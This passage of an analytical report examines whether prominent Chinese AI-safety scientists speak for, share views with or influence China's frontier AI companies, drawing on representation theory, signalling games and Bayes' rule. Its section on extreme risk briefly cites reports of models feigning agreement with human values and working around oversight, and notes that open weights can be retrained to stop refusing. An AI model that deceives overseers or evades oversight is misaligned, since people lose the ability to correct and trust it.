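# Whether China's safety-concerned scientists speak for its frontier AI companies

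## The scientists, the companies and the question

A small group of Chinese academics and former officials publicly warns that advanced AI could kill people on a large scale or escape human control. They give these warnings at conferences in China, at the United Nations, and in joint statements with foreign scientists. Five of the statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023 and held its fifth session in London in April 2026. The people who run the companies building China's most capable AI models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly outside this group, and only a few of them have signed the statements. Foreign governments and AI developers who want to know what Chinese AI companies would agree to therefore hear mainly from people outside those companies.

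### The scientists and former officials

Andrew Yao (姚期智) is the most eminent of them. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He is also the bluntest. In a 2024 speech in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

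Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) started IDAIS with Yao and two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He is a former president of the search company Baidu and is now a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.

Xue Lan (薛澜) studies public policy, and few academics in the field are closer to the government. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a July profile, lists him as dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and of its Institute for AI International Governance, and as director of the national expert committee on AI governance. He is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Tsinghua University's *薛 澜*. In 2021 he chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms for the science ministry, including a call to keep AI always under human control.

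Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and on ethics. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* introduces him at a November 2025 lecture as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. This city-level body appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a professor at Peking University. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay from a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes him as chairman and former president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. Huang was writing rather hopefully about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015. More recently he has argued that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger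 shield, and that blunting the spear would be a mistake.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) came to the subject later, after a career at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. He is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* (江, 2026) still gives him both titles in September. Logogram credits the state-backed laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhou's slogan is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that a plot of safety against capability should rise at 45 degrees.

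Fu Ying (傅莹), the diplomat of the group, was a vice minister of foreign affairs and ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines. She is the founding chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), according to the note to her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*.

Yao, Xue and Zeng also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China among the national AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States set up their institutes partly to test companies' models. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that the Chinese body did not appear to have been designed to test models.

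All of these posts are in universities, institutes and state-backed laboratories, and they give their holders access to ministers and foreign scientists. Huang's and Zhou's laboratories also train their own models. But being dean of a Tsinghua college doesn't give someone the authority to order DeepSeek to hold back a model.

### The companies

In this report, a frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose models. China has perhaps nine: the five in the table, plus ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun.

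| Company | Models | Who founded or leads it | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive | Grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded and that paid for its early work |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive | Backed by venture investors, Alibaba among them |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Tang Jie, founder; Zhang Peng, chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
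| MiniMax | MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder and chief executive | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Lin Junyang, technical lead of Qwen in January 2026 | Listed in New York and Hong Kong; Qwen is a team inside the company |

Several of these people appeared together in Beijing on January 10, 2026, at a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) names Tang, Yang and Lin among the keynote speakers. Another was Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent who had come from OpenAI, and whom a newcomer should not confuse with Andrew Yao. (Tang is a Tsinghua professor as well as Zhipu's founder, so the two worlds do touch.)

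Ownership gives a rough idea of who decides whether a model is released. Liang runs DeepSeek and built it with his own fund's money, so it would be surprising if anyone else had the last word. Yang at Moonshot has investors to keep happy, and the chief executives of Zhipu and MiniMax now also have public shareholders, who will notice if a rival releases a model first. A technical lead at Qwen can say whether a model is ready, but he works for a large corporation that sells cloud computing, and its management can presumably overrule him. These are inferences from the structure of the firms, and their internal procedures could well be messier.

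The state also influences what the companies do. Rules from 2023 require companies to evaluate generative AI before offering it to the public, though Singer and colleagues describe those evaluations as aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. Logogram judges that the party-state constrains and prods Chinese firms but does not direct everything they do. Founders can also take their views to the country's leaders without going through a professor. In the weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping.

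### Extreme risk and open weights

The scientists warn of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a collapse of basic services. The term "extreme AI risk" excludes biased hiring software and false chatbot answers, though these are real problems. It covers two ways that large-scale harm could happen.

One risk is misuse, where a person with bad intentions gets help from a capable model. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces, in Chinese and English, a statement by scientists who met in London that year. They said that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the damage a skilled attacker can do. Breaking into a hospital network or a power grid used to take a team of specialists weeks. If a model can do that work in hours, anyone with access to it can attempt such attacks, and on many targets at once. The signatories expected attackers with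 very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They saw the same change happening more slowly in biology, where models already outperform PhD-level experts on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

The other is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. This could happen without anyone intending harm, if a system pursued a goal of its own and was good enough at deceiving its overseers. Singer and colleagues point to early evidence in reports from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had in some cases feigned agreement with human values or worked around oversight. Zhou drew the same distinction in a July 2026 interview reported in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026). He said that AI as a tool can attack networks or repair them, but that as a thinking agent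 it is more like a tiger cub, which is charming when small but may turn on people once it has grown.

How a company releases a model affects both dangers. A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, which lets it check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and switch the model off if something goes wrong. Or it can release the model with "open weights", meaning that anyone can download the file. Users can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people can still use the first one.

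The London signatories call such releases "irreversible" and consider the current safeguards on open models fragile. One of the few measures they think might help is removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They also want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability above which a company must test a model before releasing it and, if necessary, delay the release.

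All five companies in the table have published weights for some of their strongest models, so the request concerns the core of their work. The scientists do not all press it equally hard. In the July interview, Zhou said that open and closed models each had their value and that companies should choose according to their business model. That is consistent with the London text, which calls for delay only where a model is dangerous enough, but a founder who wanted to keep publishing weights would find Zhou's remark much easier to accept.

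### *Anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Roughly, safety means that a system doesn't cause harm, and security means protecting something from an enemy. In Chinese politics, that something is very often the state.

The context usually shows which meaning is intended. In the London statement, for example, the Chinese term 生物安全 corresponds to "biosafety" in the discussion of laboratory containment levels and to "biosecurity" in the discussion of regions with weak defences against biological attack.

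Policy language is harder. Zhou praised the Chinese leadership for its consistency in holding to the principle 统筹发展与安全, which comes out in English as "coordinate development and *anquan*". With "safety" in the gap, a company hears that it should build AI quickly but must not let it hurt people or escape control. With "security" in the gap, it hears that it should build AI quickly while guarding the country against unrest, leaks and foreign pressure. A company could satisfy the second reading by censoring its chatbot and buying domestic chips, and never once check whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. (In the same interview Zhou compared developing AI to climbing a mountain, where every foothold has to be *anquan*. There, only "safe" makes sense.)

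The ambiguity matters at least as much for interpreting the companies' statements as the scientists'. When a Chinese developer announces that a model has passed its *anquan* evaluation, readers can't tell from the word alone whether the evaluation covered bioweapons, political speech or both.

### Why outsiders want to know

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company would release a model above some level of hacking ability until somebody had tested it. An American company that complied would lose months of sales and would want to know that DeepSeek was waiting too. Since nobody can recall open weights, a single company that published early would undo much of the others' restraint. A foreign government in these talks therefore needs to predict what particular firms would do, and a general sense that people in Beijing are worried is not enough for that.

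CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. For years before that, much of the contact was between people with no government mandate. CISS, the centre that Fu founded, has held 14 rounds of discussion with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. Foreigners who follow the subject have therefore heard more from Chinese scholars and retired officials than from Chinese engineers.

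*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. It lists as a promising signal that Xue, Zeng and Yao have all voiced concern about AI's deadly potential. That may be promising, but "China" in such a title can mean a government, a community of scholars or an industry, and concern among the scholars does not necessarily show that the industry shares it.

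### The question

So: does the public concern of these scientists tell an outsider anything about what China's frontier AI companies intend to do?

This question is easily confused with whether the scientists mean what they say, which is also reasonable to ask. Logogram observes that prominent people in China avoid contradicting the party, sometimes repeat a message on instruction, and may in some cases talk about AI safety to appear farsighted. Logogram still thinks it unlikely that the warnings are mainly a show for foreigners, because so many of the speakers gave them in Chinese to Chinese audiences and made no attempt to publicise them abroad. Xue's July 2026 interview fits that pattern. He discussed the risks of AI in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and the interview reached English readers through a newsletter, Pekingnology (2026).

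The scientists may be sincere and still not speak for the companies. Yao may believe everything he has said about the new species but have no power to delay the next Kimi model. Yang Zhilin does have that power, and he may think Yao is wrong.

If a scientist believed none of the safety concerns he voiced and was only repeating the party's line, his words would reveal nothing about his own views. But they would be some evidence that the leadership wanted the line repeated, and the leadership can pressure companies in ways a professor can't. A foreigner trying to guess what DeepSeek will do next year might learn more from him than from Yao.

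## What it means for a scientist to speak for a company

To say that Andrew Yao speaks for DeepSeek could mean that DeepSeek has authorised him to state its position, that Liang Wenfeng and the others who run DeepSeek believe roughly what Yao believes, or that DeepSeek changes what it does because of what Yao says. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Speaking for a company, believing what one says, and being able to make the company act on it are easy to confuse because a chief executive usually does all three. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman could say this for OpenAI, presumably believed at least some of it, and could tell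 his staff to act on it. A professor who says the same thing may have no such authority in any company, so each of the three needs its own evidence in his case.

### Mandate

A scientist has a mandate from a company if someone entitled to make commitments on its behalf has authorized the scientist to state its position on the subject in question.

This is close to what political theorists call formalistic representation. The term comes from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats as the usual starting point for the subject. Pitkin took representing to mean making something "present again", and she separated several ways of doing it. The formalistic kind concerns how the representative got the position (authorisation) and whether the represented can punish him for ignoring their wishes (accountability).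 It sets no standard for how well he behaves, so a member of parliament who wins a fair election and then ignores every debate is still a representative in this sense.

A mandate to speak for a company has little to do with personal belief. A company lawyer may tell a regulator that her firm considers its new model safe an hour after arguing the opposite to her managers, and her statement still commits the firm. Companies can also commit themselves by signing something. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the voluntary safety commitments that developers made around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. That signature committed Zhipu regardless of what its engineers thought of the text.

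The evidence that a scientist speaks for a company is mostly written: an announcement naming him, a signature in the company's name, or a later statement in which the company adopts his words. A disavowal or a note that he attended in a personal capacity would be evidence against it. It also helps to ask who could dismiss him for saying the wrong thing. Tsinghua could presumably remove Yao from his deanships, but Liang could not.

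Companies normally announce who speaks for them, so a scientist whom no company has named probably has no mandate. A founder might privately ask a professor to raise an idea at an unofficial dialogue so that the company could deny having proposed it. But a foreign government can't rely on an arrangement it can't confirm.

A scientist might represent the companies without being asked, through what Pitkin calls "substantive" representation. This means acting on behalf of the represented and in their interest. *Political Representation*, an article in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, adds that a substantive representative must respond to the wishes of the represented, and should be neither an independent expert nor someone who merely carries out instructions. One might argue that Yao acts on DeepSeek's behalf and in its interest, since nobody there would profit from a catastrophe, but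 he looks very much like an independent expert. To qualify, he would have to find out what the companies want, and then adjust his message or explain to them why he won't.

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld has a looser account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts him as one. By that standard, foreign officials who treat Yao as speaking for Chinese AI have made him its representative, at least in their own meetings. This seems to describe how some of these meetings work, but it can mislead the officials, because their acceptance of Yao gives him no authority over DeepSeek.

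### Shared view

A company shares a scientist's view on a given question if the people who decide what the company builds and releases hold that view too.

A scientist's similarity to a company's founder is a reason to look for agreement, but it doesn't prove that they agree. Pitkin used the term "descriptive representation" for cases where a representative resembles the people he stands for in looks, interests or experience. Yao and the founder of a model company trained in the same field and read the same papers. But a dean like Yao keeps his post if a rival's model comes out first, while a founder may lose customers and investors.

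The question has to be specific because people can agree about the danger and disagree about what follows from it. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) offers a useful way to separate the parts of a "view" in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in diplomacy. He defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

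Suppose a scientist and a founder both think human extinction would be terrible but disagree about publishing a model's weights. The scientist believes publication gives attackers a tool that nobody can take back, while the founder believes it lets defenders find flaws sooner. The scientist would settle the matter with tests by an outside laboratory, and the founder by looking at how people have used earlier models. One wants to delay the release, and the other wants to hire more safety staff. They would still give the same answer to a survey question about whether they worry about AI.

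A case study of whaling in Haas's journal issue distinguished the scientists who study whales from the managers of the whaling industry and from environmental campaigners. Haas suggests a test for telling such groups apart. If new evidence undermined the scientists' beliefs about causes, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. The whale scientists may have known the most about whale stocks, but governments still had to ask the fleets to find out how many whales they intended to catch.

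An employee can share her colleagues' view without any mandate to express it. 吕 (2026) reported in *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制* that 1,134 researchers and other staff from more than ten frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to manage its pace. A Google researcher who signed did not commit Google to anything. She may well have expressed a view her colleagues shared, but the number of signatures can't show how many shared it, since the people who disagreed had nothing to sign. The person who approves Google's releases may not have agreed.

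Statements by the companies' decision-makers on the specific question would be good evidence that they share the scientists' view, especially if they had nothing to gain by making them, as in internal memos. Public disagreement would be evidence against it. The companies' conduct is harder to interpret, because a founder who releases a risky model may think Yao is wrong, or may think Yao is right but expect a competitor to release something similar next month anyway.

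### Influence

A scientist influences a company if his speaking out changes what it does. If he has a mandate from the company or shares its views, an outsider can learn the company's position by listening to him. Influence alone doesn't make this possible, because he can have a great deal of it while opposing everything the company currently wants.

People who write technical standards can influence what a company does without speaking for it. IDAIS lists Sebastian Hallensleben as a signatory of its 2024 Venice statement and as chair of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards. If such a committee writes a testing procedure and a developer's customers start to insist on it, the developer will probably adopt it. The developer didn't appoint the chair and may think the procedure is a waste of time.

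Influence is the hardest of these claims to prove, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Haas calls the research methods "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the expert group's members and their beliefs, and traces their contacts with decision-makers over time. The difficult part is showing that the decision-makers dropped a credible alternative because of the experts, and checking whether something else explains the choice better. Haas had governments in mind, but the same steps work for a firm.

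Huang Tiejun's explanation for the delay of GPT-5 is an example of a claim that fails. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, and in mid-2025 he said the letter was why GPT-5 had still not appeared. Logogram finds this implausible. OpenAI had released several other major models since the letter, and there were many signs that it was holding back the name "GPT-5" for fear that a modest improvement would disappoint people. That explains the delay better than the letter does, so the delay is not evidence that the letter worked.

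Meetings are weaker evidence than they look, for a similar reason. At the IDAIS session in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists presented senior Chinese officials and chief executives with a set of "red lines", capabilities and behaviours that developers should never allow in an AI system. The organisers reported that the officials expressed enthusiasm, but did not report the same of the chief executives. The meeting establishes contact, an early step in Haas's procedure. Evidence for the later steps would be something like a record showing that a company postponed a planned release, and why.

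Executives can also consult experts without changing their plans. Haas observes that leaders sometimes seek advice to justify what they already want to do, and that they can share the blame with their advisers if the policy goes wrong. Earlier research on American policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. But Haas also argues that decision-makers turn to experts when they are unsure what to do, often only after a crisis. If that holds for companies, a professor whom founders usually ignore could have a lot of influence in the week after a model helped someone attack a hospital.

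### Four hard cases

A few of the scientists have careers that blur these categories.

Any authority Zhang Ya-Qin had to speak for Baidu as its president ended when he left. He presumably still understands how such a firm makes decisions, and his opinions may resemble those of his former colleagues. But they may equally have changed since he became a professor, or have been unusual at Baidu even when he worked there. He might influence Baidu through old friends at the company, but that influence would need to be traced like any other. His time at Baidu is hardly evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose founders never worked for him there.

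Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu, comes closest to fitting all three senses. His beliefs are part of what makes up the company's view, so if he sincerely says he is worried about loss of control, that is direct evidence of what part of Zhipu's leadership thinks. He can also influence Zhipu from within. Whether he has a mandate depends on the occasion. IDAIS lists him as both Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor, and it lists another Venice signatory, Sam Bowman, as both a member of Anthropic's technical staff and a professor at New York University. Few readers would take Bowman's signature as Anthropic's. They might more readily take Tang's as Zhipu's because Tang, unlike Bowman, is a founder, but Zhipu also has a chief executive and public shareholders who may see things differently. An insider's scientific opinion can differ greatly from his firm's position. Haas mentions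 atmospheric scientists at one company who held to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer although these ran against the company's immediate economic needs. Tang's position at Zhipu also gives him no authority to speak for its competitors.

Zhou Bowen can speak for Shanghai AI Laboratory, and because it trains its own models, he faces some of the same technical choices as a founder. But he doesn't face the same commercial choices, so he and the founders can't be assumed to agree about when to delay a release. He is most likely to influence companies through the laboratory's safety tests, if they choose to use them. A director's words are an imperfect guide even to what his own institution does. Logogram credits Zhou with backing his warnings by supporting one of China's largest groups of safety researchers, but finds that Huang's Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has not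 produced much, despite his calls for stronger defences.

Fu Ying, the retired diplomat, has no known mandate from any company, and her career gives no particular reason to think she shares the founders' outlook. She could still belong to an epistemic community. Haas allowed members from any discipline or profession with a strong enough claim to valued knowledge, although *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists. If Fu influences companies, she probably does so by persuading officials who then put pressure on the firms. She could speak for the Chinese state when she was a vice minister, and foreigners may reasonably wonder how much of that role remains.

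### Speaking for the state

A scientist might speak for the Chinese government but not for any company. Here too, it matters whether he has the government's authority, agrees with its leaders or changes their minds.

China's permanent representative, Fu Cong, represented the state at the Security Council session where Altman spoke. Xinhua reported in Chinese that Fu called for giving equal weight to development and *anquan*. The scientists' authority is less clear. Several of them help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer and colleagues found that the association's leaders had "credibly claimed" to have government support, but that the exact relationship was unclear. The researchers suspected that the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, though they also thought a speech by Xi showed signs of the group's influence. Logogram argues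 that Chinese intellectuals have considerable room to say what they think on questions where the top leadership has not yet settled its position.

Even if the leadership had fully authorised Yao to say that China would hold back dangerous models, his statement would be important but would not show what the companies intend. The government would have to turn the promise into a rule, and somebody would have to check that companies followed it. The association could not do this itself. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition of universities, government-backed research centres and ministry research groups, with no binding requirements for developers. The companies' own views would still matter once a rule existed. A firm that agreed with it would probably run the tests properly even where no inspector was looking, while one that thought it pointless might run the narrowest test that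 satisfied the wording and publish the weights immediately.

Governments and companies from the same country can also want different things, so an official's statements may not reflect a company's position. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Altman called for common international standards for frontier AI, while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who spoke for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

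The Council might have been able to make the same comparison for China. On the day of the meeting, the *Global Times* article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) cited a Reuters report that representatives of both companies would brief the Council. Those representatives would have had the mandate to speak for their companies that the professors lack. But Xinhua's Chinese-language report names four invited speakers, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the American company Hugging Face, and nobody from either Chinese company.

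## When one party's statement is evidence of another's intent

A scientist with no authority to speak for a company can still reveal something about its plans. Similarly, a man who says his neighbours are about to move isn't speaking for them, but he may have seen boxes in their hall. How much to believe him depends on what he would have said if they were staying. Economists and political scientists have made this idea precise, mostly for the simpler case in which people talk about themselves.

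### Costly signals

An employer can't see how good a worker is before hiring her, and every applicant has a reason to say that she is excellent. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what the employer could learn from her education instead. He called observable characteristics that a person can change, such as schooling, "signals", and those she can't change, such as age, "indices".

Schooling separates good workers from weak ones only if the good ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Spence's example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount of schooling *y* costs the weaker workers *y* and the stronger ones *y*/2, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A weaker worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with the schooling, so she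 skips it and takes 1. A stronger worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets it. The employer's belief that schooled workers are better therefore turns out to be right. The same thing happens at any threshold between 1 and 2.

If the threshold were 0.5, the schooling would be worthwhile for both groups. Everyone would make the sacrifice to get it, and the employer would learn nothing from it. So a listener shouldn't be impressed by an act just because it required a sacrifice. She should change her mind if the act would have been less worthwhile for senders without the quality she cares about, by enough to deter at least some of them.

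A sender can signal in Spence's sense without intending any message. A company that postponed a release to finish its safety tests would be signalling even if nobody there had considered foreign governments.

### Cheap talk

A statement is "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and it binds no one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that people can still learn from such talk, though usually only roughly. In its model, a sender knows a value that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both. The sender ends up reporting only a range that contains the true value.

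In an invented example, a company knows how many months of further testing its new model needs. The regulator knows only that the number is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. He wants to order exactly the delay the model needs, and the company wants one month less. If he believed precise figures, the company would always take a month off the true one, so he can't believe them. But he can believe a choice between "less than seven months" and "more than seven months". He would order the average need in each range, which is 3.5 months for the lower report and 8.5 for the higher one. A company whose model needs exactly seven months wants six, which is equally far from both orders. If the model needs less than seven months, the company does better with the lower report, and if it needs more, the company does better with the higher one, so in both cases it tells the truth. If the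 company wanted 2.5 months less than the regulator did, the dividing line would move to ten, and nothing the company said would help him.

Crawford and Sobel found that cheap talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal the whole truth if both sides want the same thing, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener does no better than if the message were meaningless. A listener should therefore change her mind after cheap talk if the speaker would have wanted to say something different had the facts been different.

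Talk can be informative even when it takes no effort or sacrifice from the speaker. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without Spence's kind of signalling. For example, people are right to believe a stranger who tells them the time, because he has no reason to mislead them.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments have a reason to lie when they make threats or promises, so they often need more than words to be believed. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can "sink costs" by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Or they can "tie their hands" by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example through a public commitment that their citizens would punish them for dropping. In Fearon's models, leaders who send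 either kind of signal don't bluff.

A listener should check different things in the two cases. A sunk cost is gone whatever the sender does next, so she should ask whether a sender with no intention of following through would have thought it worth paying just to be believed. A company that meant to publish a dangerous model might gladly pay for a small safety team if that kept regulators away. With tied hands, the sender pays only if he breaks his word, and a sincere sender expects never to pay. Here the listener should change her mind if outsiders would notice a breach and could make the sender regret it. A company's published rule against releasing any model that fails a named test could qualify, provided outsiders could see the results. (DeepSeek's risk policy belongs here to whatever extent it could really stop a release.)

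Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states in practice avoid tying their hands, and a founder who might later want to change his mind would presumably avoid it too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that both kinds of signal affected how resolved they judged a country to be. But legislators with different outlooks on foreign policy found the signals credible to different degrees, so two officials in Washington could reasonably disagree about how credible the same company rule is.

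### When the speaker is not the one in question

Spence's job applicant pays for her own schooling, and Fearon's leader has to carry out his own threat. When Andrew Yao signs a statement on AI risk, he bears any consequences himself, but the foreign listener wants to know about DeepSeek. His signature may be good evidence that he is worried, since a dean who thought the danger imaginary would be less inclined to stake his reputation on it. But the consequences of signing are the same for Yao whether Liang Wenfeng plans to hold back dangerous models or publish everything.

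Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows what the listener would need. Let R mean that the company intends restraint, in the sense that it would hold back a model it found dangerous. Let N mean that it doesn't intend this, and let S mean that the scientist makes the statement. Then the probability of restraint, given the statement, is

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / [P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | N) × P(N)]

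The denominator is simply P(S), the overall chance that the scientist makes the statement. Dividing both sides by P(R), the listener's earlier estimate or "prior", gives

P(R | S) / P(R) = P(S | R) / P(S)

P(S) is a weighted average of P(S | R) and P(S | N), so it lies between them. Assuming the listener wasn't already certain, the ratio on the right is greater than 1 exactly when P(S | R) is greater than P(S | N). So she should become more confident of the company's restraint only if the scientist is more likely to make the statement when the company intends restraint than when it doesn't. His sincerity and his Turing Award matter only to the extent that they affect that difference.

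The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The listener's initial estimate is 0.5, and the last two columns give her new estimate if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event | Probability if the company intends restraint | Probability if it does not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists sign whatever the company intends | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
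| Scientists sign, and companies can discourage signatures | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The company publishes a rule that could block its own release | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Where companies can discourage signatures, for instance, the probability that a company intends restraint, given a signature, is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. Even when a company intends restraint, a published company rule is less likely than a signature. But the rule is stronger evidence of restraint, because a restrained company is four times as likely as an unrestrained one to publish it, while the ratio for a signature is only 1.5.

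The last column shows that if companies can discourage signatures and a scientist who was expected to sign doesn't, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A signature would have raised it by much less, so a foreigner in that position should look at who didn't sign at least as closely as at who did.

Counting signatures can mislead for a related reason. Suppose three scientists sign, and the company decided separately whether to let each of them do so, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The estimate then rises to about 0.77. But if the company decided once not to object to anybody, the estimate stays at 0.6 after the second and third signatures. If the scientists would have signed regardless of the company, the estimate stays at 0.5 however many sign.

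The result also depends on the prior. A sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.1 gets only to about 0.14 after a signature that companies could have discouraged, and to about 0.31 after the company's own rule. She would be right to raise her estimate while still not believing the claim.

### Four routes from the scientist to the company

There seem to be four ways a scientist's statement could become informative about a company: the company permits the statement, the scientist knows the company's plans, the company would lose face by acting against it, or the statement later changes what the company does.

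The 0.6 in the table comes from permission. A company might be able to stop a professor from speaking because it pays for his laboratory, hires his students, or has friends in the ministry that approves his travel. If it could have stopped him and didn't, that is some evidence that it tolerates what he said. But this holds only if the company had a reason to stop him, because a founder who considers a statement too vague to matter will let it pass whatever he intends. And if the university or the ministry gave the permission, that permission is evidence about that institution rather than the company.

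A scientist who advises a company may have heard privately that it is holding back a model, and could tell a foreign colleague. The colleague then faces Crawford and Sobel's problem, because a scientist who hopes for a treaty may describe the companies as more willing to accept one than they are. If the scientist says only that "AI may escape human control", he is making a claim about AI, which he could make whatever he had heard at the company. He might even make it more urgently after learning that the company was careless, in which case his warning would be evidence against restraint. If the probability of such a warning is 0.6 when the company intends restraint and 0.9 when it doesn't, hearing it should lower the colleague's estimate that the company intends restraint from 0.5 to 0.4.

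Suppose instead that a professor says publicly that a company will delay its next model until it passes a test. If customers and officials think he is close to the company, they will blame it if it doesn't wait. A company with no such plan would want to disown the statement quickly, so its silence would be some evidence that it intends to wait. This resembles Fearon's "tied hands", except that someone else makes the commitment. Tang Jie's statements could be evidence of Zhipu's intent in this way, since he founded the company, but Fu Ying's could hardly be evidence of DeepSeek's, because nobody would hold DeepSeek to the word of a retired diplomat.

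Later influence is unlike the other items on the list, because a scientist can change a company's plans without revealing what they were. For example, a listener might think a company is 50% likely to hold back a dangerous model. If a speech has a 10% chance of persuading a company that would otherwise have released the model, the listener should raise that estimate to 55%.

### Soviet scientists and the test site

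Soviet arms control in the 1980s can serve as a test case because the archives have since opened, and historians can compare what scientists told foreigners with what the state was doing.

In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part in these events, quotes him as saying, "We do not need anyone's permission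 to make it."

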